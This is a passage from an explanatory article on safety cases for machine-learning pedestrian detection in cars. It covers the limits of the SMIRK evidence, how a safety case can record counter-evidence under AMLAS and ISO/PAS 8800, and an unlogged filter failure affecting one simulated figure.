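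The researchers conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the component is safe in its narrow setting, but they acknowledge gaps. They did not systematically work out how the argument would apply to a real car. The simulated roads contain almost nothing except what the researchers placed there, so the network saw few kinds of non-pedestrian objects. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The safety standard they followed also excludes deliberate attacks, which they left for later work.

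The evidence is less varied than the number of test images suggests. All the pedestrians in the final test are copies of three computer-generated figures: a man, a woman and a child. The training images came from the same simulator, so separate data and independent testers could not reveal a fault in the simulator.

### Recording doubts and counter-evidence

People who write a safety case know which conclusion they need, so they may look for evidence that supports it. They might choose tests that the system is likely to pass, or stop looking once every claim in the argument has some evidence. Adding more evidence could then make readers more confident without making the system any safer.

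Engineers can reply that a safety argument may include reasons to doubt its claims. AMLAS requires developers to keep a log of the errors they expect from the component. Hawkins explains that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the wider system about any requirement the AI system fails to meet or meets for only some inputs. That team can then add a safeguard or restrict where the car may drive. Developers can also record a contrary result alongside the claim it undermines, and narrow or withdraw the claim if they cannot rebut the result.

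SMIRK's log shows that this helps but is not enough. Borg and colleagues recorded that the detector had trouble with partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, and that the filter was unreliable at close range. They did not record which pedestrians the filter rejected. In their detailed results, the filter caused 2,762 extra misses across all distances, 2,546 of them in images of the man. With the filter, the system missed him in 3.8 per cent of his images, compared with 0.13 per cent for the woman. One man is not enough to show that the filter works badly for men in general, but the difference is large enough to belong in the log.

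An outsider can find this omission because Borg and colleagues published their results in detail. A company that keeps its results private could instead give someone outside the project full access to them and ask that person to argue that the system is unsafe.
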